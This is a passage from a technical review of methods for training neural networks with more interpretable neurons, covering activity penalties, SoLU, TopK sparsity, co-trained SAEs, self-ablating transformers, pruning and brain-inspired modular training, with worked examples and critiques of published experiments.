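A researcher can instead use a penalty that rescaling does not change. One way is to fix the length of each neuron's outgoing weights, as SAE designers do with decoder directions. Another is to multiply each activation by the length of its outgoing weights before adding it to the penalty, so that α cancels.

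Dividing by the size of the activations also works, if it is done neuron by neuron. If the layer's L1 sum is divided by the length of its activation vector, the network can't lower the penalty by shrinking the whole layer, but it still can by shrinking individual neurons. For example, the activations (1, 1, 1, 1) have a ratio of 2. If the network shrinks three of them to 0.1 and enlarges those neurons' outgoing weights to compensate, the ratio falls to 1.28, though all four neurons are still active. A safer version divides each neuron's average activation by its own root mean square over the batch. For a neuron that is active on a fraction p of examples, always at the same strength, this equals √p. The estimate is poor for rare features, because any neuron that is active once in a batch of N examples scores 1/√N, however rare its feature is.

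Layer normalisation makes the problem worse. If a penalty acts on the residual stream, the network can shrink everything its components write to it, and the normalisation before each component restores the size. No weight has to grow, so weight decay does not counteract the shrinkage and even adds to it.

### When the pressure separates features

If the weights are limited, an activity penalty favours some rotations over others, because neurons that mix features need larger biases. Let a and b be features that are each 1 or −1 with equal probability. A neuron that represents a and never goes negative needs a bias of at least 1. One that represents (a + b)/√2 needs a bias of at least √2, since a and b can both be −1.

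| | Separate: a + 1 and b + 1 | Mixed: (a ± b)/√2 + √2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation, summed | 2 | 2.83 |
| Average squared activation, summed | 4 | 6 |

A covariance penalty is zero for both pairs, but an activity penalty is lower for the separate pair, whether it sums activations or their squares. The activity penalty also increases with the constant that was added in the discussion of correlation penalties to let a mixed neuron pass through ReLU.

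Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, turned this into a theorem. They assume that the features are independent, with mean zero and the same symmetric range. Each neuron's activity is non-negative and equals a weighted sum of the features plus a bias. Among such representations with a given total variance, those with the least average squared activity have neurons that each respond to at most one feature. A second theorem replaces the fixed variance with the requirement that the network reconstruct its data exactly, using outgoing weights of fixed total size. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to brain cells that respond to a single variable, such as an animal's position.

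The limit on weights is essential, as Whittington and colleagues explain in a correction to their paper. If the outgoing weights only have to be finite, the network can shrink its activity by any factor and enlarge the weights to match, so no best solution exists. The correction also restricts the second theorem to neurons that are linear in the features. The theorem is false without this restriction, because a mixed, nonlinear representation can reconstruct the data with half the activity of the best linear one.

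For nonlinear networks the evidence is experimental. The team trained small networks on mixtures of six independent features and found that the features separated only when non-negativity, the activity penalty and the weight penalty were all present. In deep networks with nonlinear inputs, only the later layers separated the features. Sparsity constraints did not produce the separation, so the team attributes it to ReLU's non-negativity rather than the zeros ReLU creates. This fits the table, where the neuron a + 1 is monosemantic although it is active on half of all inputs. It would be active on almost every input if the feature were spread evenly between −1 and 1.

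Independence is a stronger assumption than necessary. If a and b have a correlation of 0.6 but all four combinations still occur, every number in the table stays the same. A correlation penalty would then favour the mixed pair, but the activity penalty still favours the readable one.

*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact condition under which the best linear network with squared activity and weight penalties represents features in separate neurons. The condition depends on the joint range of the features, meaning which combinations of extreme values occur in the data. The best network separates the features if every neuron that mixes them would need a squared bias larger than the sum of the squared biases of separate neurons, after an adjustment for correlations. This condition holds if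 all combinations of extreme values occur.

If two uncorrelated features, a and b, have mean zero and each range from −1 to 1, separate neurons for them need biases of 1 each, which add 1² + 1² = 2 to the penalty. The bias that a single neuron for a + b needs depends on the minimum value of the sum.

| Lowest value of a + b in the data | Bias needed | Squared bias | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
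| −2 (both can be lowest at once) | 2 | 4 | separate |
| −1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | separate |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | mixed |

The switch comes at −√2 (about −1.41). The data, plotted on a plane, fill a square with one corner cut off, and mixing is better once the cut reaches the circle of radius 1 around the centre. If the features are correlated or have unequal ranges, the circle becomes an ellipse. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which deleting a single point near a corner changed the best representation from separate to mixed. They also show that having all the corners present is enough for separation under other measures of activity.

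They also tested the idea in nonlinear networks. In one task, each image had a single lit pixel, and a ReLU network had to output which of nine regions contained the pixel and which of nine positions the pixel had within that region. When region and position were independent, the hidden neurons separated them only with activity and weight penalties. Removing corner combinations from the data caused strong mixing, but removing combinations along the diagonal did not. Correlations that left all combinations possible caused less mixing than removing corner combinations did at the same level of statistical dependence.

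The same work shows that a neuron can seem polysemantic because the observer doesn't know all the features. In a simulation of an animal tracking three objects with correlated positions, the network represented each object with separate neurons. An observer who knew about only two of the objects would find neurons that seem to mix them, although those neurons represent only the third. Some apparently polysemantic neurons in language models could be of this kind, since nobody has a full list of the features.

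Language models differ in important ways from the networks this theory describes. The proofs of Dorrell and colleagues assume more neurons than features, which rules out superposition. They also assume perfect reconstruction, so a combination of features counts fully even if it occurs only once in the dataset. When the team allowed reconstruction errors, the network ignored very improbable combinations, and many combinations of features in text are that rare.

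The L1 penalty discourages a network from spreading a feature over several neurons, but it also has the weakness that it does not discourage several features from sharing a neuron if each is absent most of the time and positive otherwise. If a and b are two such features, the average of a + b equals the average of a plus the average of b, so one neuron that responds to both incurs the same penalty as two neurons that respond to one each. Any pressure against sharing must therefore come from the task loss. A squared penalty is larger for the shared neuron, but only on inputs where both features are present, and those are rare in the cases where superposition helps most.

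### Starting from negative biases

Since the L1 penalty acts partly by lowering biases, a researcher could also lower them directly. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* tests this with 512 artificial features, each present in one input out of 64 on average. A fixed random projection compresses them into 64 numbers, and a network with one layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons works on those. There were three tasks:

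- recover the original features;
- convert the 64 numbers into a different random projection of the same features;
- recover the absolute values of features that can be positive or negative.

The researchers switched on one feature at a time and divided each neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses to all features. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if the ratio exceeded 0.999.

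On the first task, networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In the best network, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each and another 5 had two. The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, and the polysemantic ones had positive biases. Compression makes absent features look weakly present, and a negative bias acts as a threshold that removes these false signals while letting strong ones through.

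The team then started training with biases of about −1. No neuron was active at first, so no gradient reached the weights. They therefore applied weight decay to the biases alone, which slowly moved the biases towards zero until neurons began to respond. They switched the decay off for the second half of training. Networks trained this way became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with about the same loss as before.

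The best network trained with an L1 penalty on activations was about as monosemantic as the one with negative starting biases, which had a comparable or slightly lower loss. An L1 penalty that is too strong harms performance on the task, and one that is too weak leaves neurons polysemantic. With negative starting biases, the network settles into a polysemantic solution if the biases rise too quickly, and training takes very long if they rise too slowly. The two methods can be combined, since the biases change where training starts and the penalty changes the loss.

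Adding neurons lowered the loss until there were as many neurons as features. After that, the loss hardly changed, but the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising. Starting from negative biases raised the loss slightly with 256 to 512 neurons and lowered it with more than 512. The researchers tentatively conclude that polysemanticity is a network's response to having too few neurons.

The method was less reliable on the absolute-value task, which takes longer to learn and also required a high learning rate or a slower rise of the biases. Some polysemantic neurons remained even in the best networks. Networks with 64 inputs had 65 such neurons, which together added a small, nearly linear correction to every output. When each example contained about 128 features on average, twice the number of inputs to the network, almost no monosemantic neurons were left.

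Adding noise during training indirectly produces similar biases. Bricken (2025), in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, trained autoencoders with 10,000 neurons to reconstruct small images from noisy copies. The more noise he added, the more negative the biases became and the fewer neurons were active. A neuron well below its threshold blocks noise, and noise is unlikely to switch off a neuron well above it. The networks stayed sparse after he gradually removed the noise, with no noticeable loss of performance. Rescaling does not reduce this pressure towards sparsity, because the pressure acts through the task loss, which rescaling leaves unchanged. However, the experiments used images, and most of the neurons that formed were simple detectors of edges and spots.

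### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, put the pressure into the activation function instead of the loss. A softmax linear unit (SoLU) replaces the usual nonlinearity in the MLP layers of a transformer with

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The fraction gives each neuron a share between 0 and 1, and the shares add up to 1. If one neuron is much stronger than the rest, its share is close to 1 and its value barely changes. If several neurons are equally strong, the total is split between them, so each becomes much smaller. The fraction therefore suppresses features spread over many neurons but preserves those aligned with a single neuron.

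On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. The team then added a layer normalisation directly after the SoLU, which restored the lost performance. With this addition, each SoLU model from 1 layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters) performed like an ordinary model within 5% of its own size.

To measure interpretability, the team drew 60 neurons at random from the SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary model at each of five sizes. Team members then rated the mixed set without knowing which model each neuron came from. For each neuron, they spent one or two minutes on about 20 text excerpts that activated it strongly, and marked it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

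In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of neurons were interpretable with SoLU, compared with about 35% in ordinary models. In the 64-layer models, the shares were 42% and 33%. With 60 neurons from each model, a gap of that size could easily be chance. The team suggests that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater cannot recognise in two minutes. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU versions, so part of the gain did not come from SoLU.

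This comparison is better controlled than most in this field, since the models had matching losses and the raters did not know which model they were judging. Its weak point is the added normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by their standard deviation. The table shows two signals of the same length passing through a layer of eight neurons.

| Input | Largest activation after SoLU | Length after SoLU | Length after normalisation |
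|---|---|---|---|
| one neuron at 4, the rest at 0 | 3.55 | 3.55 | 2.83 |
| four neurons at 2, the rest at 0 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 2.83 |

SoLU makes the spread-out signal four times shorter than the concentrated one, and the normalisation then makes their lengths equal again, so the next layer receives both at full strength. This is another form of the rescaling escape, but it does not require larger weights. The raters, however, saw the activations before the normalisation, when the spread-out signal was still small.

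Elhage and colleagues suspected that their models used this route, and proposed that SoLU creates two tiers of features. Features aligned with single neurons dominate whenever they are present. The others remain spread over many neurons and have a large effect only when no aligned feature is active.

To check, they collected texts at all levels of activation, before and after the normalisation. For neurons that had seemed interpretable, many more texts did not fit the interpretation after the normalisation, especially among the weak activations. One team member sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", and found that unrelated texts were much more common among weak activations after the normalisation than before it.

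The sorting was informal, and the person doing it knew which examples were which. The recovery of the loss is also ambiguous, because the normalisation may have made training easier too, which was the team's original reason for adding it. But the observations fit together. Performance dropped when SoLU suppressed spread-out features and recovered when the network had a way to restore them, and unrelated responses then appeared in the small activations, where the theory predicts them. I therefore count this as a documented, though not fully proven, case of a network keeping what a constraint was meant to remove.

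The team later added a note that it had become more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations, especially in models designed to make those activations clean. The rise in the ratings from 35% to 60% shows that more neurons had one dominant feature, but not that the models had less superposition. A fairer test would rate the activations that the next layer receives, including weak ones.

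### Training a network together with an SAE

An activity penalty on neurons assumes that neurons are where the features ought to be. Researchers can drop that assumption by training SAEs alongside the network and penalising the network when its activations are hard to rebuild from a few SAE entries. The loss becomes

prediction loss + average over SAEs of λ × (reconstruction error / activation size + SAE sparsity loss)

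The division by activation size is there to stop the rescaling escape.

A small experiment tried this with a four-layer transformer of width 64 that predicts Shakespeare's text one character at a time. The transformer had SAEs before and after every layer, each with a target of about 10 active entries. After training, the experimenters set these SAEs aside and trained new ones on both this network and an ordinary one. They then replaced each network's activations with an SAE's reconstruction and measured how much the prediction loss rose.

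Across ten pairs of networks, the loss rose less in the regularised networks for a given number of active entries. The improvement was reliable at most positions but less reliable at the third layer. Replacing the activations at all positions at once also raised the loss less in the regularised networks. These networks had a slightly lower prediction loss before any replacement, perhaps because the extra term reduced overfitting on a small text.

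Training new SAEs was a sensible control. The original ones had been trained together with the network, so good results from them might have been weak evidence about the network itself. The results with new SAEs show that the network's activations had become easier to describe with few directions, and the lower prediction loss makes it unlikely that the network had simply become worse at its task.

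These measures cannot show that the directions mean anything to a person. The network could have packed several features into each SAE entry, which would improve both sparsity and reconstruction. The experimenters saw no sign of this when they worked with the features, but they did not score the features. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs can achieve similar reconstruction scores on transformers with random weights and on trained ones.

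The main comparison is also less demanding than it looks, because it allowed about 50 active entries, and 64 suitable directions are enough to rebuild any vector of width 64 exactly. A test with ten active entries in a much wider network, with blind ratings of the features from both versions, would be more informative about readability. It would also need to include scores for the ordinary neurons, because the penalty acts on the residual stream and does not directly make any single neuron clearer.

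## Fixing the number of active neurons

An L1 penalty depends on the size of activations, so a network can lower it by making them smaller. TopK sets the number of active neurons directly. For each token, it keeps the K largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. The researcher chooses K before training and has no λ to tune.

### One token in a layer of six neurons

Suppose an MLP layer has six neurons and K = 2. For simplicity, the layer's output is a single number, the sum of each neuron's activation times its outgoing weight. The loss is ½(output − 3)², so the best output is 3.

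| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of inputs | 1.2 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.3 | −1.1 |
| After ReLU | 1.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| After TopK | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outgoing weight | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Derivative of the loss with respect to the activation | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The output is 1.2 × 0.5 + 2.0 × 1 = 2.6, which is 0.4 too low. In a real layer, each neuron's outgoing weights form a vector, and the output is a sum of at most K such vectors.

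For the two neurons that TopK kept, the derivative is the output error, −0.4, times the outgoing weight. Both derivatives are negative, so training raises both activations. The other four neurons get a derivative of zero, so this token does not change their weights. That includes neuron 3, which could have helped the most. If its activation rose to 1.21, it would displace neuron 1, and the output would be 1.21 × 0.8 + 2.0 = 2.97. But a gradient measures the effect of tiny changes, and a tiny change to neuron 3 does not affect the output because neuron 3 would still rank below neuron 1.

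Rescaling the layer no longer gets around the sparsity constraint. If all six activations shrink to a tenth of their size and the outgoing weights grow tenfold, TopK keeps the same two neurons active and the output stays the same. TopK also leaves the active neurons' values unchanged, whereas an L1 penalty shrinks them.

Rescaling a single neuron does have an effect, because it changes the ranking. Multiplying neuron 5's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten raises its activation to 3.0, the largest of all, but the neuron would still add only −0.3 to the output. TopK selects the neurons with the largest activations, so it does not always select the ones that matter most to the output.

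### How neurons die, and how training revives them

Under TopK, a neuron can die even if its weighted sums are positive, because K other neurons may always have larger ones. It then receives no gradient and cannot improve, while the selected neurons keep training. In the TinyStories comparison of penalties, 35% of neurons died in the model that kept 10% active.

The usual remedy is resampling, which gives dead neurons new weights during training. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a careful version for SAEs:

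1. At four points in training, find the neurons that have not fired in the last 12,500 steps.
2. Measure the SAE's error on about 800,000 inputs, and draw one input for each dead neuron with a probability proportional to the squared error. An input with three times the error is nine times as likely to be drawn.
3. Point the neuron's decoder direction and its encoder weights along that input. Make the encoder weights only a fifth as long as the average for living neurons, and set the bias to zero.
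4. Clear the optimiser's record of past gradients for those weights.

Each revived neuron starts with an input that the SAE handles badly, and its small encoder weights keep it from disturbing the other neurons. This method worked better than restarting with random weights or not resampling at all, but it still caused sudden jumps in the loss, and training diverged when the team resampled too often.

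The method does not transfer directly to an MLP inside a language model. An SAE has to reproduce its input, so an input it reconstructs poorly also indicates what the new neuron should output. An MLP has no such target, and random restarts are simpler there.

A low count of dead neurons can also be misleading, because it depends on how rarely a neuron must fire to count as dead. Many of the SAE neurons that Bricken and colleagues studied fired about once in ten million tokens, and almost none of these were interpretable.

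Researchers can also introduce the limit gradually. Takahashi and colleagues use

output = α × (all activations) + (1 − α) × (activations after TopK)

and lower α from 1 to 0 over the first 20% of training. At α = 0.5, neuron 3 in the example would output 0.45 and receive half its usual gradient, so it could still learn to compete. They report that this greatly improved training.

### Trading width for sparsity

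The most detailed study of TopK inside the MLP is *Sparse Transformer*, in which Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained 35 language models on TinyStories. Each had five layers, a residual stream of width 256 and M × 256 neurons per MLP, where M was 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. K was 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited. Every model trained on about 4.9 billion tokens. Every 1,000 steps, the team gave random new weights to any neuron active on fewer than 5 in a million tokens.

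The final loss fitted a simple formula fairly well (R² = 0.944):

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Doubling the width lowers the predicted loss by about 2.6%, and halving K raises it by about 1%. According to the formula, a network that goes from K = 64 to K = 8 needs about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the same loss. The team concludes that moderate widening can offset the loss added by strong sparsity, and sees this as a way to build larger interpretable models.

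Going from no limit to K = 8 had a larger effect. The team's main model, with K = 8, needed eight times the width of an ordinary model to reach the same loss (M = 32 instead of M = 4). The formula is also imprecise. It predicts a loss of about 1.44 for the main model, but the true value was 1.466. That error of about 0.025 is more than half the predicted effect of tightening K from 64 to 8.

The team cites mixture-of-experts models as a precedent for such widening. In these models, a small router selects a few blocks of neurons for each token, and the network skips the others. Plain TopK saves less computation because the network must compute all 8,192 weighted sums in a layer to find the eight largest.

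Dead neurons also limit width. They made up 3.5% of neurons in the main model, but 22.9% at M = 64 with K = 8 and 15.7% at M = 64 with K = 16. With eight winners per token, the average neuron in a layer of 8,192 is active on at most one token in 1,024, and doubling the width halves that share.

Performance can drop much more when the limit applies to more of the network. Takahashi and colleagues applied TopK to the residual stream, which carries everything that one layer passes to the next, so the limit is harsher than one inside the MLP. They kept 64 of 2,048 entries in their widest models and trained on educational web text. In the 24-layer version, perplexity rose from 9.33 to 11.63. Accuracy on the easier part of ARC, a multiple-choice science test, fell from 64% to 33%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. They describe the accuracy differences as a few points,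 which is true of some of their tests but not this one.

### Are the sparse neurons readable?

*Sparse Transformer* scored 100 random neurons from each of four models using detection, in which GPT-4o mini predicted from a neuron's description which of 20 new texts activated it. Half of the texts activated the neuron, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

| Model | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
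| Ordinary, M = 1 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Ordinary, M = 4 (same loss) | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Ordinary, M = 32 (same width) | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| TopK, M = 32, K = 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

This experiment includes both a loss-matched and a width-matched baseline, which few in this field do, so neither a weaker model nor extra width explains the gain. However, the intervals account only for the choice of neurons. All 35 models used the same random seed, so the variation in scores between training runs is unknown.

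Automated scores of this kind are also higher for neurons that fire on a single word. When Bricken and colleagues randomised a transformer's weights, its SAE features had a higher median automated score than those of the trained transformer, because many of the randomised model's features responded to only one token. TopK may produce more neurons of that kind, which are easy to describe but not always informative.

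The team also examined 20 random neurons by hand, including their weak activations, and found a specific meaning for each. One responds to the word "lesson" in the moral at the end of a story. At a tenth of its peak strength, it responds to phrases such as "learned that", which fit that meaning.

Other neurons are less consistent. One responds most strongly to the colon or dash before a surprising object, as in "something they had never seen before:", but its weak activations include the word "It" in a sentence about a foolish act, which has no obvious connection to surprise. The raters knew which model they were looking at and did not examine ordinary neurons in the same way.

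### Circuits of about 12 neurons

For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the main model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. The team ranked MLP neurons by their effect on this probability, then searched for a small set that could preserve it. Keeping 11 neurons and setting all other MLP neurons to zero preserved 96% of the probability. Setting only those 11 to zero left 20% of it, while setting 11 random neurons to zero had almost no effect.

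The circuit is easy to follow. Neurons in the first layer respond to "for", "something" and "to". Others in the first two layers respond to hunger and to named characters, and later neurons promote verbs and then "eat" itself. Forcing the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

For 15 of 16 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons kept at least 95% of the model's original probability. The median circuit size was 12 neurons. For five of those 15 prompts, however, the model kept at least a third of its original probability without the circuit. The most extreme case was "She brushed her hair and looked in the", where three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but removing them left 90% of the probability. Other neurons can evidently produce the same prediction, so those three do not fully explain it.

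The rule itself makes small circuits more likely. With five layers and K = 8, at most 40 MLP neurons are active on any token, so a circuit for a short prompt has at most a few hundred candidate neurons. This makes the computation easier to trace, but it is not evidence that the network learned simpler computations.

*Sparse Transformer* did not search for circuits in an ordinary model. Arora and colleagues needed on the order of 100 neurons for subject–verb agreement, but their model was far larger and their circuits had to work for many sentences. The *Sparse Transformer* circuits also keep all the attention heads and rely on setting neurons to zero, which can put a network in a state that never occurs in training.

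### Compressing the sparse layer

A network whose neurons are fairly readable can serve as a reference for testing other methods. The team trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer of the main model, each with 8,192 features and K = 8 to match the layer. They compared each neuron's outgoing weights with the closest direction each method learned. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.46 for the SAE. The SAE did worse even though the layer's output was a sum of eight directions, as SAEs assume. This is another reason to be cautious about using SAE scores to judge a penalised network.

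The team also used this layer to study how polysemanticity develops. They trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the layer's 8,192 sparse neurons, so it had to do the same computation with an eighth as many. They then measured the average activation of every dense neuron when each sparse neuron was active, and of every sparse neuron when each dense neuron was active.

About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the activation linked to a typical sparse neuron, while a typical dense neuron drew 80% of its linked activation from about 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron combined four unrelated functions: predicting body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and time expressions after "upon". The weights of dense neurons resembled a weighted average of the weights of the sparse neurons they combined, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared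 with 0.15 for shuffled pairings.

Sparse neurons that were often active together tended to share dense neurons, even though superposition causes the least interference when features that share neurons rarely occur together.

The figure of 150 follows largely from the other numbers. If each sparse neuron uses about 20 dense neurons and there are eight times as many sparse neurons as dense ones, each dense neuron is used by about 160 sparse neurons on average. The dense layer also learned only to copy outputs, with a squared-error loss, not to predict text. The result shows that compression can produce polysemantic neurons, but those in an ordinary language model may form differently.

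### Why cross-entropy can reward shared neurons

Three years earlier, Bricken and colleagues had given up on training language models to have monosemantic neurons. They had made activations so sparse that neurons typically fired alone. This removed superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. The researchers blamed cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token.

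Their argument uses one neuron that is either on or off. Exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, is present at a time, and each has its own correct next token. The network predicts one set of probabilities when the neuron is on and another when it is off. The table adds the squared error of the same predictions for comparison.

| Neuron fires on | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
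|---|---|---|
| nothing | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 0.75 |
| A only | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A and B | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.50 |

If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts A's token perfectly but splits its prediction among three tokens the rest of the time. If it fires on both A and B, the network always splits its prediction between two tokens. Cross-entropy is lower with the polysemantic neuron, because an on-off signal carries the most information when it is on half the time. Squared error is the same in both cases. Bricken and colleagues point out that SAEs train on squared error and so do not have this problem.

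The argument depends on the number of neurons. With four neurons, one active at a time, each feature can have its own neuron, and the cross-entropy can fall to zero. The network benefits from features sharing neurons only when it has more useful features than neurons.

A larger K gives the network another way to share neurons among features. Six neurons with K = 2 can form 15 pairs, so the network can assign one pair to each of 15 mutually exclusive features. Each neuron then responds to five features. If it raises the scores of the five corresponding tokens, the correct token gets two contributions and every other token gets at most one, so the loss approaches zero as the weights grow. If six features instead had a neuron each and the other nine had none, the loss would be (9/15) × ln 9, or about 1.32. A hard limit on the number of active neurons therefore doesn't rule out superposition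 unless K is 1.

*Sparse Transformer* partly answers this argument by training models on cross-entropy with K = 8 and getting neurons that were much more readable than ordinary ones. At least for simple text, this is evidence against Bricken and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from their own failed attempts, that the approach was not viable. The ordinary model with 8,192 neurons per layer scored only 0.667, which shows that width alone is not enough.

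But the result does not test the argument on data with many rare features, where it is strongest. TinyStories has a small vocabulary and simple plots, so five layers of 8,192 neurons may be enough to give most useful features their own neuron. Web text has far more rare features, and any practical width would leave many of them without their own neuron. Even with a score of 0.866, a neuron could still represent several features, since its description can list more than one.

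A direct test would keep K = 8 and reduce the width. If Bricken and colleagues are right, neurons should become less readable as features outnumber them, even though no more neurons are active on each token. The published scores include only one sparse model, but the team has released all 35, so other researchers could run this test without training anything.

### Sparse during training, ordinary afterwards

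Ferrao, Mikaelson and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Ablating Transformers*, applied the limit only during training. They trained eight-layer models with about three million parameters on TinyStories, adding learned gates that choose k neurons and k attention units in each layer. The network processes every text twice in parallel, once with everything active and once with only the chosen units, and training minimises the sum of the two prediction losses. Units just below the cut-off still receive some gradient because the backward pass treats the choice as gradual. After training, they removed the gates, leaving an ordinary transformer.

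The "local" version selects units separately in each layer, while the "global" version selects them for all layers in a first pass through the whole network. The team then measured the size of the circuit for one task, which was to complete sentences such as "Then, Tom and Anna went to the park. Tom gave a ball to" with the right name. The table shows four of the eight gated models.

| Model | Circuit edges | Active SAE features | Perplexity | L1 norm |
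|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79 | 7.2 | 5.73 | 0.44 |
| Local, k = 8 | 36 | 5.0 | 6.47 | 0.67 |
| Local, k = 4 | 30 | 4.0 | 6.58 | 0.76 |
| Local, k = 2 | 54 | 4.9 | 6.55 | 0.71 |
| Global, k = 2 | 30 | 4.6 | 6.66 | 0.73 |

All eight gated models had smaller circuits than the ordinary model, and SAEs needed fewer active features to describe them. The team automatically scored the neurons of only one gated model (global, k = 2), where the average explanation score rose from 0.41 to 0.46.

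These gains came with 13% to 22% higher perplexity, and Ferrao and colleagues did not include a loss-matched baseline. Circuit size does not consistently rise or fall with k, which suggests that much of the variation between the gated models is noise. The search keeps an edge only if removing it changes the output by more than a fixed amount, so a model that is worse at the task may have fewer such edges. Ferrao and colleagues do not report how well each model performed the task.

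They describe their result as more interpretability with less sparsity, because the L1 norm rose in every gated model. Their methods section defines this norm as a normalised sum of the model's weights, while the introduction calls it a norm of activations. Training used no weight decay, so nothing kept the weights small. Under either definition, the higher norm shows that the gated models had larger weights or activations, but not whether more of their neurons were active.

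The experiment still challenges the idea that a network has to be sparse to be readable. The finished models run without any limit on activity, yet their circuits were smaller than those of the ordinary model. Training the models to predict well with a few units per layer may have concentrated the important computation in those units, even when the others are also active. The theorems of Whittington and colleagues suggest something similar, since they allow a neuron to be monosemantic while active on half of all inputs.

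The unrestricted half of the loss also trains the remaining units to be useful, but nothing requires them to be interpretable. A small circuit for one task could therefore coexist with a large remainder whose features are entangled, much as SoLU seems to have left spread-out features beneath the interpretable ones. A researcher could test this by removing the gates, counting how many neurons are active on each token, and measuring how much the loss rises when only the k strongest are kept.

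## Penalising connections by length, by module and by attention link

A limit on activity controls how many neurons are active on each input, but every neuron can still receive signals from the whole previous layer. Suppose two successive layers have 1,000 neurons each, and eight in each layer are active at a time. At most 64 connections carry a signal on any one input, but the next input can use 64 others, and the full wiring diagram still has a million connections. If each neuron in the second layer instead has only ten incoming connections, the diagram has 10,000, and they are the same for every input. A reader can then be sure that a neuron with no path to another never affects it, whatever the input.

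A penalty on connections can also discourage the rotations that a correlation penalty allows. Two neurons that each copy one input have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose absolute values add up to 2. If the neurons instead compute the sum and difference of the inputs, each divided by √2, the total is about 2.83. An L1 penalty on weights therefore favours the neurons that each copy one input, though this only helps interpretability if the inputs are themselves interpretable.

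### Pruning and image neurons

Engineers prune networks (remove weights) mainly to save memory and computation. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, asked whether pruning also changes how interpretable the neurons are. Pruning might improve interpretability if the extra weights only obscure a simpler function, or reduce it if a smaller network has to compress its concepts.

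They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection. They then removed the 20% of weights with the smallest absolute values, reset the others to their values from early in training, and trained again. They repeated this many times, with three different random starts.

They scored the neurons with network dissection, which compares each neuron's activations on a set of images with labels that people have given every pixel for colours, textures, objects and scenes. The method marks the image areas where the neuron's activations are in its strongest 0.5%. It then divides the area covered by both the marks and a label by the area covered by either. A neuron counts as interpretable if this ratio exceeds 0.05 for at least one label.

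Pruning did not increase the number of interpretable neurons among the 2,048 in the last group of layers. The number stayed about the same until only 16.8% of the weights remained, then fell gradually along with accuracy. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable neurons were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still detected the same concept.

The threshold is lenient. If a neuron marks 100 pixels, a label covers 100, and they share 10, the ratio is 10/190, or 0.053. That neuron passes although 90% of what it marks lies outside the concept, so the test could miss a change in polysemanticity. The test also scores neurons, not the paths between them. A neuron with 2,048 possible inputs would still have about 340 after this much pruning, which is too many to follow. Gao and colleagues kept only about one weight in 1,000, so we cannot tell from this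 result what happens at that sparsity.

### Making long connections expensive

An ordinary L1 penalty treats all connections alike, so the few that survive can run anywhere. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, wanted the survivors to form modules, groups of neurons with many connections inside and few to the outside. They took the idea from brains, where a long connection uses more energy and space than a short one. Their method, Brain-Inspired Modular Training (BIMT), gives every neuron a position and minimises

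prediction loss + λ × (Σ d|w| + y Σ|b|)

where w runs over the weights, b over the biases, and y is the vertical distance between layers. The length d of a connection is

d = A × |difference in horizontal position| + y

with horizontal positions from 0 to 1. Setting A to zero gives an ordinary L1 penalty. For the values that Liu and colleagues used on formulas, A = 2 and y = 0.1, a weight of 1 adds 0.1 to the sum if it runs straight to the next layer. It adds 1.1 if it crosses half the layer and 2.1 if it crosses all of it.

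Training can get stuck with a useful neuron in the wrong place. Suppose hidden neuron P is at the far left, but its only input and output are at the far right, while neuron Q is at the far right and its only input and output are at the far left. If all four weights are 1 and each connection has length 2.1, the cost is 8.4. Gradient descent would have to weaken these connections and build new ones, which would raise the prediction loss during the change. BIMT therefore swaps neurons every 200 steps if a swap lowers the cost. Swapping P and Q, along with their weights, lowers it to 0.4.

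A swap changes where neurons sit in the diagram, but not the network's connections or the function it computes. It does affect later training, because the penalty then penalises the shortened connections less. But a researcher could also rearrange the neurons of any trained network to make a tidier diagram, so a fair baseline for BIMT is an L1 network rearranged in this way.

### What readers could see in BIMT networks

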